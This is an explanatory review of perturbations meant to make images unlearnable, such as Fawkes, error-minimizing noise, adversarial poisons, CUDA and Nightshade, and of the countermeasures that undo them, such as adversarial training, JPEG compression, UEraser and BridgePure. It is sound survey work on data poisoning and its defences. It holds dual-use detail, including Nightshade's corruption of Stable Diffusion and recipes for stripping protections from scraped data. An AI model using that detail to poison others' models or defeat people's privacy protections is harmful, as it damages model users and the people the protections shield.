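# The track record of perturbations meant to stop models from learning

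## What are these perturbations, and what would it mean for one to work?

A protective perturbation is a small change made to a photograph, an artwork or a text before its release. People can use the altered version much as they would the original, but a machine-learning model trained on it should learn little or learn something wrong. Researchers have built such perturbations for face photos, paintings and whole image collections. The idea extends to AI models' answers, which a rival could otherwise use as training material.

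Suppose a woman wants to share portraits of herself without helping strangers identify her. Before posting them, she runs them through a program that changes the brightness of many pixels by amounts too small to notice. A company copies the portraits from the web, along with millions of other people's, and uses them to build a facial recognition system. Months later, a street camera photographs her and the company looks her up. She couldn't perturb the camera's picture, so whether the system identifies her depends on what it learned from the portraits she posted. *Fawkes* (Shan, Wenger and colleagues, 2020) presented a program for this situation. The company they had in mind was Clearview AI, which had by then collected more than 3 billion online photos.

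In this story, the woman is the protector, the party that alters data to prevent learning, and the company is the learner, the party that trains a model on the protected material. The research literature has no settled terms for these roles. Huang, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Unlearnable Examples*, call the person who alters the data the "defender". Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues (2021), in *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition*, call that person the "attacker" and the company the "defender", though they concede that the company is the one intruding on someone's privacy. They follow an older convention in computer security, where whoever tampers with training data is the attacker. A successful defence therefore means that the woman's protection worked in the first paper's terms, but that it failed in the second's.

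### From a scraped photo to a trained model

A model's behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers called weights. To train the model, a developer runs examples (the training data) through it, measures how far its outputs are from the right answers (the loss), and repeatedly adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the loss. The developer keeps other examples aside as test data, because a model can do well on its training data and badly on anything new. Protective perturbations rely on this difference in performance, because the developer trains on altered pictures but wants a model that works on ordinary ones.

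Few models are trained from scratch, because it is far cheaper to fine-tune a finished one, which means continuing its training on a smaller collection of data. Training the first version of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, cost about $600,000, according to *Nightshade* (Shan, Ding and colleagues, 2023). In *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI*, Hönig, Rando and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a generator on just 18 pictures per artist to test how well it could copy each artist's style.

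Facial recognition doesn't need even that. It relies on a feature extractor, a model that turns a picture into a list of numbers, with similar lists for pictures of the same person. In the set-up that Radiya-Dixit and colleagues treat as standard, the company runs every scraped photo through a ready-made extractor and stores the resulting list with the person's name, so "learning" a face means little more than storing it. Given a new photo, the company computes its list, finds the closest stored one and returns the name attached to it. A cloak, the kind of perturbation that Fawkes adds, moves the woman's stored lists towards those of some other, dissimilar person. The list from the street camera's photo still reflects her real face, so the closest stored list is a stranger's and the company gets the wrong name.

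A learner can also use distillation, which means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher, such as thousands of answers collected from a competitor's chatbot. The protector is then the company that runs the teacher, and it can alter the wording of the answers. Antidistillation means altering them so that students improve less.

### How much an invisible change can do

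A digital photo usually stores each pixel as three numbers, for red, green and blue, each between 0 and 255. The perturbation budget is the largest change the protector allows to any of these numbers. For images it is often 8/255, which means that no number may change by more than 8 levels, about 3% of the full range. A red value of 120 can become anything from 112 to 128, but a value of 3 can only become something from 0 to 11 because, as *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) explains, results have to stay within the range the format permits. Each number therefore has at most 17 possible values, and the pixel has at most 4,913 possible colours. The budget doesn't limit how many pixels change, and usually nearly all of them do. Huang and colleagues adopted 8/255 because earlier work had found such changes imperceptible. Other protectors use different limits. Fawkes, for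 example, caps an estimate of how different the original and altered pictures look to a person.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) explains how a change of 3%, which people cannot see, can matter to a model. Suppose a model scores a picture by multiplying each of its *n* numbers by a weight and adding up the results. Raising every number by ε where its weight is positive, and lowering it by ε where its weight is negative, pushes the score up each time, by a total of ε × *m* × *n*, where *m* is the average size of a weight. A small colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 numbers, so with ε at 8/255 the score rises by about 96*m*. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out; if all the weights are equally large, they typically move the score by less than 2*m*. The strength of a perturbation therefore depends on its direction, and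 the protector needs a model to compute that direction.

Real networks are more complicated than one weighted sum, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they behave enough like one to be misled by small changes. They changed the category that GoogLeNet, an image classifier of the time, assigned to a photo by shifting each pixel value by about one brightness level. The altered photo is an adversarial example, an input changed slightly so that a model misreads it but a person does not.

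NIST (2025), the US standards agency, classes adversarial examples as attacks on a finished model at the moment of use, and tampering with training data as data poisoning. The woman's problem is harder than fooling a finished model, because her changes have to affect a model that has not been trained yet. Protective perturbations use the mathematics of adversarial examples but, like poisoning, act through the training data. They also have to work when the labels are correct, since the woman can change the pixels of her portrait but cannot stop the company from labeling it with her name.

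She does not have the company's model either, so her program computes the perturbation against a surrogate, a model it can access. She hopes the effect will carry over to the company's model, which is called transfer. She has some reason to expect this, since researchers had found by 2014 that one adversarial example often fools several models with different designs and training data. But nothing guarantees transfer between a given pair of models, let alone to a model built five years later.

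### What the protector may want

Protectors who use much the same technique can want quite different things, and discussions of whether "it works" often go wrong at this point.

Huang and colleagues tried to make a dataset from which a model learns so little that it does no better than guessing on ordinary pictures. They used error-minimizing noise, which leaves the training procedure almost no error to correct. Fawkes was instead designed to teach the learner's model something false about one person, "to mislead rather than frustrate". The reason was practical: a system that plainly fails on one person's photos may alert the company, whereas a system trained on her cloaked photos recognises them correctly and appears to work.

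Nightshade has a third purpose, which is to damage the learner's model for everyone who uses it. Its makers report that 50 altered images could make a version of Stable Diffusion draw a cow whenever a prompt mentioned a car, and that about 250 such attacks on different words left the model unable to produce meaningful pictures. An artist who uses Nightshade may gain no direct protection for her own style, but the hope is that companies will decide that scraping without permission is too risky.

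An owner who uses radioactive data, by contrast, allows the learning and only wants to be able to prove it afterwards. In *Radioactive data*, Sablayrolles, Douze and colleagues (2020) shifted the images of each category slightly in a secret, randomly chosen direction in a feature extractor's representation, then checked whether a suspect model's weights leaned in those directions. Marking 1% of the training images was enough for detection with a p-value of about one in 10,000, meaning that a model never trained on the marked images would show a lean at least that strong about once in 10,000 cases. The trained model's accuracy changed by no more than about 0.1 percentage points. The method was required to have this little effect on accuracy, which would count as a total failure for Huang and colleagues' perturbations.

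### Measures of success

The usual measure of whether a perturbation prevents learning is clean test accuracy, which is how often a model trained on protected data classifies unaltered pictures correctly. Low accuracy means the protection worked. Huang and colleagues computed noise using one network, ResNet-18, and added it to all the training pictures in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten categories. They then trained a different network, DenseNet-121, on the altered pictures. Its clean test accuracy was 20%, compared with 95% after training on unaltered data and the 10% expected from guessing.

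When only some of the data carry the noise, as would nearly always be the case on the open web, accuracy is harder to interpret, and the useful comparison is with a model trained without the protected data. With 80% of the pictures protected, a ResNet-18 still reached 86.9% accuracy. It reached 84.3% when trained on the clean 20% alone, and 95% when none of the pictures were altered. The protected pictures therefore added about two and a half points instead of the more than ten they would have added unaltered, so the noise worked better than the 86.9% suggests.

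"Unlearnable" has mostly meant unlearnable for the one task that the protector tested, and a model that fails at that task may still have learned to do others. In another experiment, Huang and colleagues protected the photos of 50 people in a collection of more than 10,000. The trained model named those 50 correctly only 16% of the time, against 86% for everyone else. Yet it remained good at deciding whether two photos showed the same person, even for the 50, because it had learned what to look for from the other faces. *How Far Are We from True Unlearnability?* (2025) reports a similar result on a larger scale. Existing methods did little harm to performance on Taskonomy, a dataset for training models on several visual tasks at once.

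For face cloaks, researchers report a protection rate, the share of a person's unaltered photos that the facial recognition system misidentifies. This rate has to be compared with the system's error rate for people who don't use cloaks. In tests by Radiya-Dixit and colleagues, an ordinary system misidentified unprotected people 8% of the time, so a protection rate of 8% would mean the cloak had no effect.

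Imitation of an artist's style can't be scored by counting right answers, and automated measures of stylistic similarity have proved unreliable, so Hönig and colleagues asked people to judge. Participants compared two generated images, one from a model fine-tuned on an artist's protected work and one from a model fine-tuned on the same artist's unprotected work, and chose the better image or the closer match in style. If the protection works, they should almost never choose the image from the model trained on protected art, whereas choosing it half the time means the protection had no visible effect. The participants were online workers because most of the artists the researchers approached were reluctant to join a study of the tools' weaknesses. Hönig and colleagues argue that lay opinion still matters because most people who might buy an imitation are not artists.

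Tests of antidistillation compare the accuracy of a student trained on the teacher's altered answers with that of a student trained on unaltered ones. They should also report the teacher's accuracy, because a company could always ruin its rivals' students by giving its customers bad answers.

All of these measures leave out the resources the learner had to use. In *Adversarial Attacks for Good*, a survey of the field, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) propose counting the extra data, computing power and queries a learner needs to get a usable model despite the protection. On that view, a perturbation that eventually fails may still have been worth applying if getting round it took a lot of these resources.

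### Passive and adaptive learners

These figures also depend on how the learner behaved in the experiment. A passive learner trains in the standard way, as if nobody had altered anything. An adaptive learner knows or suspects that someone has, and changes its data preparation or training accordingly.

Radiya-Dixit and colleagues tried both on the same protected photos. Against a standard feature extractor, two versions of Fawkes and a similar tool called LowKey did well, with error rates of 55 to 77% for protected people. Then the researchers acted as an adaptive learner. They ran public photos of other people through the protection tools, which anyone could use, and fine-tuned the extractor to give the clean and cloaked versions of each face the same name. They did not need to know how the tools worked. Afterwards the system recognised protected people as reliably as anyone else.

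This follows from the order of events. The protector publishes one perturbation, and the learner, who then has the altered files, can choose any training method it knows and needs only one that works. An experiment with a passive learner tries a single method, often the one the protector had in mind when designing the perturbation. Failing that test is enough to show that the protection doesn't work, but passing it leaves the other methods untested. Hönig and colleagues badly weakened Glaze, a tool that cloaks artistic style, without even adapting to it. They only swapped the fine-tuning script its makers had used for another common one.

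Tests with passive learners show what happens in the narrower case where a company scrapes in bulk and never checks for perturbations. For some protectors, that may be the case that matters, at least for a while. But a passive learner can also keep the files and train a better model on them in a few years, still without knowing that anyone altered them. Experiments on today's models cannot rule out that the better model would learn from the files despite the perturbations. Zhang and colleagues found in 2026 that researchers still tested most protections mainly against learners that did not adapt, or adapted only weakly.

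## How can small noise make a dataset useless for training?

Protective noise adds a pattern that is easier to learn than a photo's real features, such as a cat's ears and whiskers, and that predicts the label better, but only in the training data. The noise can't work by removing information, because a change of 8 brightness levels leaves the ears and whiskers visible.

### A toy example

Suppose a learner wants a model that tells cats from dogs in small colour pictures, each stored as 3,072 numbers scaled from 0 to 1. The protector makes a random list of 3,072 plus and minus signs. In every cat picture, she raises a number by 8/255 where the list has a plus and lowers it by 8/255 where the list has a minus. In every dog picture, she does the opposite.

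People can't see the pattern, but a model can detect it by adding the numbers marked with a plus and subtracting those marked with a minus. The protector's changes shift this total by 3,072 × 8/255, or about 96, upwards for cats and downwards for dogs. The original picture is unrelated to the random signs, so its contributions mostly cancel out. If its numbers typically differ from mid-grey by 0.25, they vary the total by only about 14.

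The model now has two clues, each with a weight that starts at zero. The first is ear shape, which counts as +1 for pointed ears and −1 for floppy ones, and matches the label (+1 for cat, −1 for dog) in 90% of the pictures. The second is the pattern total, which in units of 14 is around +7 for protected cats and −7 for protected dogs. With the standard loss for two categories and a step size of 1, the first training step sets each weight to half the average of clue times label. The weight is ½ × (0.9 − 0.1) = 0.4 for ears and ½ × 7 = 3.5 for the pattern. A protected cat now scores about 24, and a score of 5 already means more than 99% confidence. The loss is nearly zero, so later steps change almost nothing and the weight for ears stays at about 0.4.

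Ordinary pictures have no pattern, so their pattern total is a random number of typical size 1. The model gives this number a weight of 3.5, so it outweighs the ears. The model gets about 54% of these pictures right, barely better than guessing. If it had trained on unaltered pictures, it would have relied on the ears and got 90% right.

### Error-minimizing noise

The protector in this example chose her pattern by hand. Huang and colleagues computed theirs with a surrogate model, by solving a problem with two nested minimizations:

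minimize over θ: the average over all pictures of [ minimize over δ: L(f(x + δ; θ), y) ], with every entry of δ between −ε and ε

Here *f* is the surrogate and θ its weights, *x* is a picture and *y* its label, δ is the noise, ε is the perturbation budget and *L* is the loss. Both minimizations lower the loss. The weights change to predict the labels better, and the noise changes to make the labels easier to predict. In adversarial training, the inner problem is instead a maximization, so the model learns to predict the labels even when the noise makes that as hard as possible.

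The procedure alternates between training the surrogate and improving the noise. For CIFAR-10, the surrogate (a ResNet-18) trains on ten small batches of noisy pictures. Its weights then stay fixed while the procedure improves the noise on every picture, and the cycle repeats. Each round of training has to be short, because a surrogate that had learned to recognise the pictures by their content would already have a low loss, leaving little for the noise to reduce. The process stops once the surrogate misclassifies fewer than 1% of the noisy pictures.

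The noise improves by projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats one small update:

new x′ = clip( x′ − α × sign(gradient of L at x′) )

The gradient shows whether raising each number in the noisy picture x′ would raise or lower the loss. The update moves every number by α in the direction that lowers the loss, and clipping then keeps each number within ε of its original value. Huang and colleagues used an ε of 8 levels, an α of 0.8 levels and 20 updates per turn, enough to move a number from one end of its permitted range to the other. Changing the minus sign to a plus would produce error-maximizing noise, the kind usually used in adversarial examples.

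This version is sample-wise, so each picture gets its own noise. In the class-wise version, all pictures with the same label share one perturbation, which the procedure builds up from examples of that class. Class-wise noise takes about 10% as much computation as an ordinary training run, compared with 60% for sample-wise noise. Class-wise noise is also easier to expose, because averaging all the pictures in a class blurs their content but leaves the shared noise.

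In 2021, Huang and colleagues added protective noise to every image in the CIFAR-10 training set and trained a new ResNet-18 on the result. Sample-wise noise cut clean test accuracy from 94.77% to 19.93%, and class-wise noise cut it from 94.95% to 16.42%. These learners were passive, and adaptive learners later did far better. The presence of noise alone can't explain the drop, because random sample-wise noise with the same budget left accuracy at about 90.5% in a separate CIFAR-10 test.

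Huang and colleagues also tried error-maximizing noise. When the noise differed from picture to picture, the network learned almost normally. Class-wise noise did more harm, but accuracy rose to about 50% early in training before it fell, so someone who stopped training at the peak could keep a partly useful model. They concluded that only error-minimizing noise worked in both forms.

### Adversarial examples as poisons

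About five months later, Fowl, Chiang and colleagues (2021) contradicted that conclusion in *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons*. Their sample-wise error-maximizing noise, under the same size limit, reduced a ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 6.25%, worse than guessing. They computed the noise against a fixed model trained on clean data, using 250 updates per picture where Huang and colleagues had used 20. They also made the noise withstand the random crops and flips routinely applied to training pictures. Either difference could account for the conflicting results.

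Error-minimizing noise makes a dog picture look even more like a dog to the surrogate. Error-maximizing noise makes it look like something else, say a cat, while the label still says "dog". Fowl and colleagues argued that a network trained on such pictures learns to associate faint cat features with the label "dog", and then calls real cats dogs. This would explain accuracy below chance, because the network is consistently wrong. They tested this by giving each altered picture the label that the surrogate assigned to it, so a dog picture with cat features was now labeled "cat". Accuracy on clean pictures rose from 6.25% to 75.69%. The noise therefore contained real information about the categories, but it had been paired with the wrong labels. Someone training on the pictures could not easily relabel them this way, since doing so requires the surrogate.

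The choice of wrong category also matters. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 categories and more than a million pictures, untargeted noise, which pushed each picture towards any wrong category, reduced accuracy from 66.56% to 36.63%. Noise that pushed all pictures of one category towards the same wrong category reduced it to 1.45%. Fowl and colleagues suggest that the untargeted noise mostly pushed pictures towards a few wrong categories, so it helped little in predicting labels and the network could ignore it.

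### Noise that needs no surrogate

If the noise only has to be easy to learn, the protector may not need a surrogate. In *Autoregressive Perturbations for Data Poisoning*, Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues (2022) generated noise from a simple rule in which each value is a weighted sum of the values before it. For example, the rule "each number is the average of the previous two" produces 6, 2, 4, 3, 3.5 from one starting pair and −3, 5, 1, 3, 2 from another. The sequences look unrelated, but in both, the average of any two neighbours minus the next number is zero. In a picture, the rule applies within a sliding window of 3 by 3 pixels, where eight values determine the ninth. Each category has its own rules, one per colour, and each picture has its own random starting values.

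Convolutional networks, the most common kind of image classifier at the time, slide small grids of weights over a picture and compute weighted sums. A grid with the right weights gives zero wherever the noise follows one category's rule, so its output identifies the category. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues proved this and chose by hand the weights for a three-layer network that classifies the noise perfectly. The same ten sets of rules worked on three datasets of ten categories each.

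Sadasivan, Soltanolkotabi and Feizi (2023) blurred the pictures instead of adding noise. Their method, Convolution-based Unlearnable Dataset (*CUDA*), assigns each category a secret random filter, which is a 3 by 3 grid of weights. One weight is 1 and the other eight lie between 0 and 0.3. Each new pixel is a weighted sum of the matching 3 by 3 block of old ones. Because blurring changes pixels most along edges, a change can far exceed 8 levels without making the picture unrecognisable. Protecting CIFAR-10 took 10.8 seconds, compared with about 24 minutes for error-minimizing noise.

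A control experiment shows that the blur itself does little damage. When Sadasivan and colleagues used one filter for all categories, the trained network still reached 90.47% on clean pictures, compared with 18.48% when each category had its own. They then blurred the test pictures too. The network trained on CUDA data got 99.91% right with the matching filters, but only 2.53% when the filters were swapped between categories. It was classifying the filters and made almost no use of what the pictures showed, much like the toy model with its pattern. Kim and Sandoval-Segura later made CUDA data more useful for training by sharpening and filtering the pictures (*Learning From Convolution-based Unlearnable Datasets*, 2024).

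The table lists the clean test accuracy that each method's paper reported for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with every training image protected and a passive learner. The papers set different limits on the perturbation, so the figures don't strictly rank the methods.

| Method | Surrogate | Limit on the change | Trained on unaltered data | Trained on protected data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error-minimizing, sample-wise | Yes | 8 levels per number | 94.77% | 19.93% |
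| Error-minimizing, class-wise | Yes | 8 levels per number | 94.95% | 16.42% |
| Adversarial poisons | Yes, trained on clean data | 8 levels per number | 94.56% | 6.25% |
| Autoregressive | No | About 5 levels on average | 93.62% | 11.75% |
| CUDA | No | Set by the strength of the blur | 94.66% | 18.48% |

### Why do networks learn the noise?

Adversarial poisons work at least as well as Huang and colleagues' noise, even though they start from the opposite goal. Huang and colleagues' explanation, that their noise leaves training nothing to correct, therefore can't hold in general. Networks also train on adversarial poisons without difficulty. Fowl and colleagues' ResNet-18 correctly classified 99.99% of the poisoned training pictures but only 6.16% of the same pictures without the noise.

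Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Availability Attacks Create Shortcuts*, looked for what the different kinds of noise had in common. They labeled the noise alone with the pictures' labels and trained a linear model on it. Such a model computes a single weighted sum for each category. It fitted error-minimizing noise perfectly and untargeted adversarial noise with 91.5% accuracy, but its accuracy on the clean pictures was 49.9%. The noise was thus almost linearly separable, meaning that weighted sums are enough to tell the categories apart. This was unexpected for sample-wise noise, because Huang and colleagues had thought it had no explicit correlation with the label. Yu and colleagues concluded that the noise acts as a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in training but not afterwards.

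To test whether a shortcut is enough to make a dataset useless for training, researchers generated linearly separable noise from random numbers, without a surrogate model. Generating the noise took less than three seconds, and it lowered a ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 13.54%. The noise had to consist of blocks of identical values, because separable noise that varied from pixel to pixel lost its effect when training used ordinary random crops and flips. A shortcut therefore also has to survive the routine changes made to images during training.

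Noise does not have to be linearly separable to make a dataset unlearnable. *What Can We Learn from Unlearnable Datasets?* (Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues, 2023) gave the counterexample of autoregressive noise, which is harder to separate linearly than clean CIFAR-10 images. Sadasivan and colleagues found that CUDA's changes are not linearly separable either. Both methods rely on regularities that convolutional networks learn easily and linear models do not. The broader shortcut explanation still holds if "easy to learn" means easy for the network being trained.

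Sandoval-Segura and colleagues also found that networks trained on such data learn useful features, not only shortcuts as had been assumed. Giving these features different weights produced high accuracy on clean pictures. The toy model likewise has the right clue about ears, but with too small a weight to matter.

*How Far Are We from True Unlearnability?* offers an explanation based on the loss landscape, or how the loss changes with the weights. In a flat part of the landscape, changing the weights barely affects the loss, so training gets little information about how to adjust them. The paper measures flatness one layer at a time, as the largest change in training loss that a small, fixed-size change to that layer's weights can cause. In ResNet-18s trained on CIFAR-10, most layers were flatter by this measure after training on unlearnable examples than after training on clean data, and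 they became flatter still as training continued. Adversarial poisons were an exception. The paper classes them as ordinary poisoning rather than true unlearnability, so its explanation doesn't cover the method with the lowest accuracy in the table above. Flatness could also be a by-product of shortcuts, since a network whose loss is already close to zero is often in a flat region.

The most recent of these explanations uses mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. For quantities *a* and *b*, it is the average of log[ p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b)) ], where p stands for probability, and it is zero when the two are independent. *Why Do Unlearnable Examples Work* (Zhu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) compared a network's internal features for clean pictures with those for the protected versions. The estimated mutual information was 0.71 for a network trained on clean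 data and 0.67 with random noise, but between 0.50 and 0.64 for nine kinds of unlearnable examples. Methods that lowered it more also tended to lower accuracy more, with a rank correlation of 0.78, where 1 means the two rankings match exactly.

The two extremes, random noise and the researchers' own method, strengthen that correlation considerably. It is about 0.57 among the eight earlier kinds of unlearnable examples alone. Autoregressive noise, for instance, reduced mutual information more than any of the other seven but ranked only fifth for damage to accuracy. Mutual information is also hard to estimate for data with many dimensions, although the other estimators Zhu and colleagues tried showed similar trends.

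Zhu and colleagues' results for networks of different depths are harder to explain by linear shortcuts alone. Adversarial poisons hardly affected a two-layer network, which reached 56.15% accuracy after training on clean CIFAR-10 pictures and 55.78% after training on poisoned ones. The same poisons reduced a ResNet-18 to 11.21%. If the poisons worked only through a linear shortcut, the simpler network should have learned it too. Zhu and colleagues suggest that deep networks amplify small changes from layer to layer, until the features of a poisoned picture bear little resemblance to those of the original. A linear model works directly on the pixels, which the perturbation budget keeps close to their original values.

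It is less clear that low mutual information causes the failure. A network that responds to the noise and ignores the picture will have unrelated features for the protected and clean versions, so low mutual information may only be a sign that the network has learned a shortcut. The measure has still helped researchers design stronger noise. Zhu and colleagues showed that, under certain assumptions, making the features of same-category pictures more alike lowers an upper limit on the mutual information. Their method based on this result, MI-UE, reduced the accuracy of a ResNet-18 to 9.95% and of the two-layer network to 17.82%, lower than any of the eight earlier methods they tested. But strong JPEG compression of the protected pictures before training brought the ResNet-18 back above 80%.

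## What brought learning back on "unlearnable" datasets?

The low accuracies reported so far came mostly from passive learners. Adaptive learners have recovered most of the lost accuracy, sometimes just by converting the images to greyscale or compressing them as JPEGs.

Researchers usually test a new method under their own conditions, which makes results hard to compare. In *APBench*, Qin, Gao and colleagues (2023) therefore tested nine protections against the main countermeasures under the same conditions. They protected every CIFAR-10 training picture, trained a ResNet-18 and measured its accuracy on clean pictures. The network reached 94.32% when trained on unaltered data. The table gives their results, in per cent, for six of the protections.

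| Protection | No counter-measure | Adversarial training | Greyscale | JPEG | Strong augmentation | Diffusion purification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error-minimizing noise | 20.78 | 82.51 | 92.03 | 80.72 | 93.61 | 75.62 |
| Robust error-minimizing noise | 17.47 | 77.46 | 92.27 | 85.44 | 92.43 | 82.42 |
| Adversarial poisons | 6.27 | 79.92 | 11.01 | 84.08 | 79.05 | 87.75 |
| Linearly separable blocks | 13.06 | 81.38 | 64.70 | 80.14 | 92.83 | 76.90 |
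| Autoregressive noise | 11.74 | 81.15 | 35.17 | 84.75 | 90.12 | 88.60 |
| One-pixel shortcut | 14.69 | 14.95 | 19.88 | 78.48 | 77.99 | 66.16 |

For each of the nine protections, at least one countermeasure raised accuracy above 78%, and for five of the nine, at least one raised it above 90%. No single countermeasure worked best against all nine, so someone training a model may have to try several and test each on clean images. A few hundred images would be enough, and the person training the model could label them.

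### Adversarial training and robust noise

Adversarial training works because small noise is easier to undo than the content of a picture. At every training step, the learner changes each protected picture to raise the loss as much as possible within a limit called the radius, then trains on the result. In the cat-and-dog example, a radius of 8 brightness levels is enough to cancel the protector's pattern but not to turn pointed ears into floppy ones, so the ears become the more reliable clue.

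Tao and colleagues showed in 2021 that adversarial training broke the protections of the time. *Robust Unlearnable Examples* (Fu, He and colleagues, 2022) measured how large the training radius had to be. Against error-minimizing noise with a budget of 8 levels, a ResNet-18 reached 22.08% accuracy with a radius of 1 level, 71.43% with 2 and 88.62% with 4. Against adversarial poisons, a radius of 1 was enough to reach 92.16%. Adversarial training also lowers accuracy on unaltered data, from 94.66% to 89.51% at a radius of 4.

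Fu and colleagues replied with robust error-minimizing noise, which adds a third step to the earlier formula:

minimize over θ: the average over all pictures of [ minimize over δ: [ maximize over a: L(f(x + δ + a; θ), y) ] ]

*a* is the learner's adversarial change, whose entries lie between −r and r, and δ is the protector's noise, with budget ε. The protector looks for noise that keeps the loss low even after the learner makes the change that raises it most. The procedure also averages over random crops and flips, without which the noise gives almost no protection. When protector and learner both used a radius of 2, accuracy was 25.41% with the averaging and 91.69% without it.

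Noise designed for a radius of 4 limited a ResNet-18 to 30.69% accuracy when the learner used a radius of 2, and to 48.16% when it used 4. But once the learner's radius r is at least as large as the noise bound ε, the learner can choose a = −δ, which restores the original picture, so the noise can't push the worst-case loss below the loss on that picture. The learner also picks r after the protector has published the data. With a radius of 8, accuracy on robust noise rose to 77.46% in APBench and 85.47% in *BridgePure* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2024). Even at a radius of 4, a DenseNet-121 reached 81.48% on robust noise, compared with 83.27% on unaltered data.

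*Re-Thinking Data Availability Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks* (Fang and colleagues, 2024) later reported noise that lowered accuracy after adversarial training by up to about 30% compared with earlier methods. But adversarial training is optional, and greyscale conversion alone undid nearly all the effect of Fu and colleagues' noise.

Adversarial training fails completely against the one-pixel shortcut. This protection changes a single pixel in each picture by far more than 8 levels, so the small changes used in adversarial training can't reverse it.

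### Greyscale and JPEG compression

Qin and colleagues took greyscale conversion and JPEG compression from *Image Shortcut Squeezing*, a 2023 paper by Liu, Zhao and Larson. Greyscale conversion replaces each pixel's red, green and blue values with one weighted average, which removes patterns that consist mainly of differences between the colours. JPEG compression describes each small block of a picture as a mixture of coarse and fine patterns and stores the fine ones least precisely. APBench uses JPEG quality 10 out of 100, which rounds most faint, fine-grained noise to zero.

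Greyscale is therefore unreliable. It brought accuracy above 92% for two protections in the table but left it at 11% for adversarial poisons. JPEG compression worked against all six protections but never raised accuracy above 86%, partly because it damages the images themselves. In *When Priors Backfire*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) found that compression at quality 10 lowered a fine-tuned ResNet-18's accuracy from 84.10% to 73.95% even when the data was unprotected.

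A larger comparison in *Dual-branch Robust Unlearnable Examples* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) supports this. It tested 12 earlier protections and a new one. JPEG compression restored accuracy to between 79% and 82% for 11 of the 12 earlier protections. Because these protections use such different kinds of noise, the similar results suggest that the compression itself limited accuracy and that little of the protection was left. The exception was CUDA, at 43.31%. CUDA blurs images instead of adding fine-grained noise, so compression leaves much of the blur in place.

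### Strong augmentation

Developers routinely augment training pictures by cropping, flipping or blending them, and in APBench these mild changes did little against most protections. UEraser, which the same researchers had proposed earlier in 2023, uses much stronger changes. Its strongest version makes five randomly distorted copies of every picture, for example with uneven brightness or shuffled colour channels, and trains only on the copy with the highest loss. If the noise still reveals the label in one copy, the loss on that copy is low and UEraser discards it. The network therefore trains mostly on copies in which it has to use the picture's content to predict the label.

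UEraser had the best result against four of the six protections in the table. It needs more computation than ordinary training because it evaluates several copies of each picture and trains for longer.

In *A Gradient based Adversarial Augmentation Framework for Mitigating Unlearnable Datasets* (October 2026), Dang, Sura and Xiong tried to replace the random choice of distortions with a learned one. They trained a surrogate model on protected pictures until it relied on the noise, then used its gradients to find the combinations of up to 18 operations that raised its loss most. Against error-minimizing noise, the learned combinations brought a ResNet-18 to 80.0% accuracy, compared with 77.29% for random combinations of the same operations. UEraser reached 83.88% under the same training conditions.

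The learned combinations also transferred badly. Those learned on error-minimizing noise reached only 22.10% on autoregressive noise, where UEraser reached 89.36%. With a ResNet-18, UEraser did better on all six protections that Dang and colleagues tried, all from 2023 or earlier. They argue that a protector would struggle to adapt to their method because the search would shift to operations the protector had not anticipated, but they have not tested this.

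### Projecting out linear patterns

If a weighted sum is enough to read the label off the noise, the learner can find that weighted sum and remove it. This is the idea behind orthogonal projection, which Sandoval-Segura and colleagues proposed in *What Can We Learn from Unlearnable Datasets?* The learner trains a linear model on the protected pictures and takes its list of weights, *w*, for each category. It then removes from every picture the part that lies along those weights. For a single list, the calculation is:

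x′ = x − (x·w / w·w) w

where x·w means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. In the cat-and-dog example, *w* would be close to the protector's list of plus and minus signs. The subtraction sets the pattern total to about zero in every picture, protected or not, and changes little else. With ten categories, the learner removes at most ten directions out of 3,072.

Projection should work on linearly separable noise and fail on other kinds, and tests by Wang, Zhang and colleagues largely support this. It raised a ResNet-18's accuracy from 22.73% to 89.73% for linearly separable blocks, and from 25.32% to 88.98% for the one-pixel shortcut, whose label depends on individual pixel values. Accuracy after projection was only 29.45% for autoregressive noise and 28.66% for CUDA, neither of which is linearly separable. For error-minimizing noise it was in between, at 64.37%,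 although linear models fit that noise perfectly.

### Diffusion purification and leaked pairs

A diffusion model is an image generator trained to turn random noise into pictures step by step. To purify a protected picture, the learner adds enough random noise to mask the protective perturbation, then uses the model to remove both. In tests by Wang, Lu and colleagues, AVATAR, a 2023 method of this kind, restored accuracy on CIFAR-10 to between 88 and 91% for nine protections.

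That result overstates how useful the method is, because AVATAR's diffusion model was trained on all 50,000 unprotected CIFAR-10 training pictures, and anyone who had those would not need the protected ones. A test on faces is more realistic because the diffusion model was trained on a different collection of faces. Models trained on the purified faces reached between 78% and 87% accuracy for three protections, compared with 87.84% for unaltered data. Another purifier, D-VAE, needs no clean pictures and still restored accuracy to between 83% and 90% on CIFAR-10.

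BridgePure, proposed by Wang, Lu and colleagues, learns to reverse one particular protection. The learner collects a small number of unprotected pictures of the same kind, such as photos from before the owner started using the tool, and runs them through the protection tool to get pairs of original and protected pictures. It then trains a diffusion model from scratch on the gradual change from original to protected, and runs this change backwards on the protected pictures it wants to use. Because the process starts from the protected picture, it loses less detail than ordinary purification.

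With 500 pairs, equal to 1% of the CIFAR-10 training set, accuracy returned to above 93% for seven of nine protections, against 94.01% for unaltered data. It reached only 84.34% for robust error-minimizing noise and 86.81% for adversarial poisons. With 4,000 pairs, accuracy was between 92.9% and 94% for all nine. Wang, Lu and colleagues report the best of four settings for each protection, so a learner who can't check every setting might do slightly worse.

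The pairs help far more than their clean pictures would alone. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 categories, 500 pairs helped more than adding 4,000 unprotected pictures to the training data. When only ten of those categories mattered, five pairs from each were enough to raise accuracy on them above the level reached by training on unaltered data.

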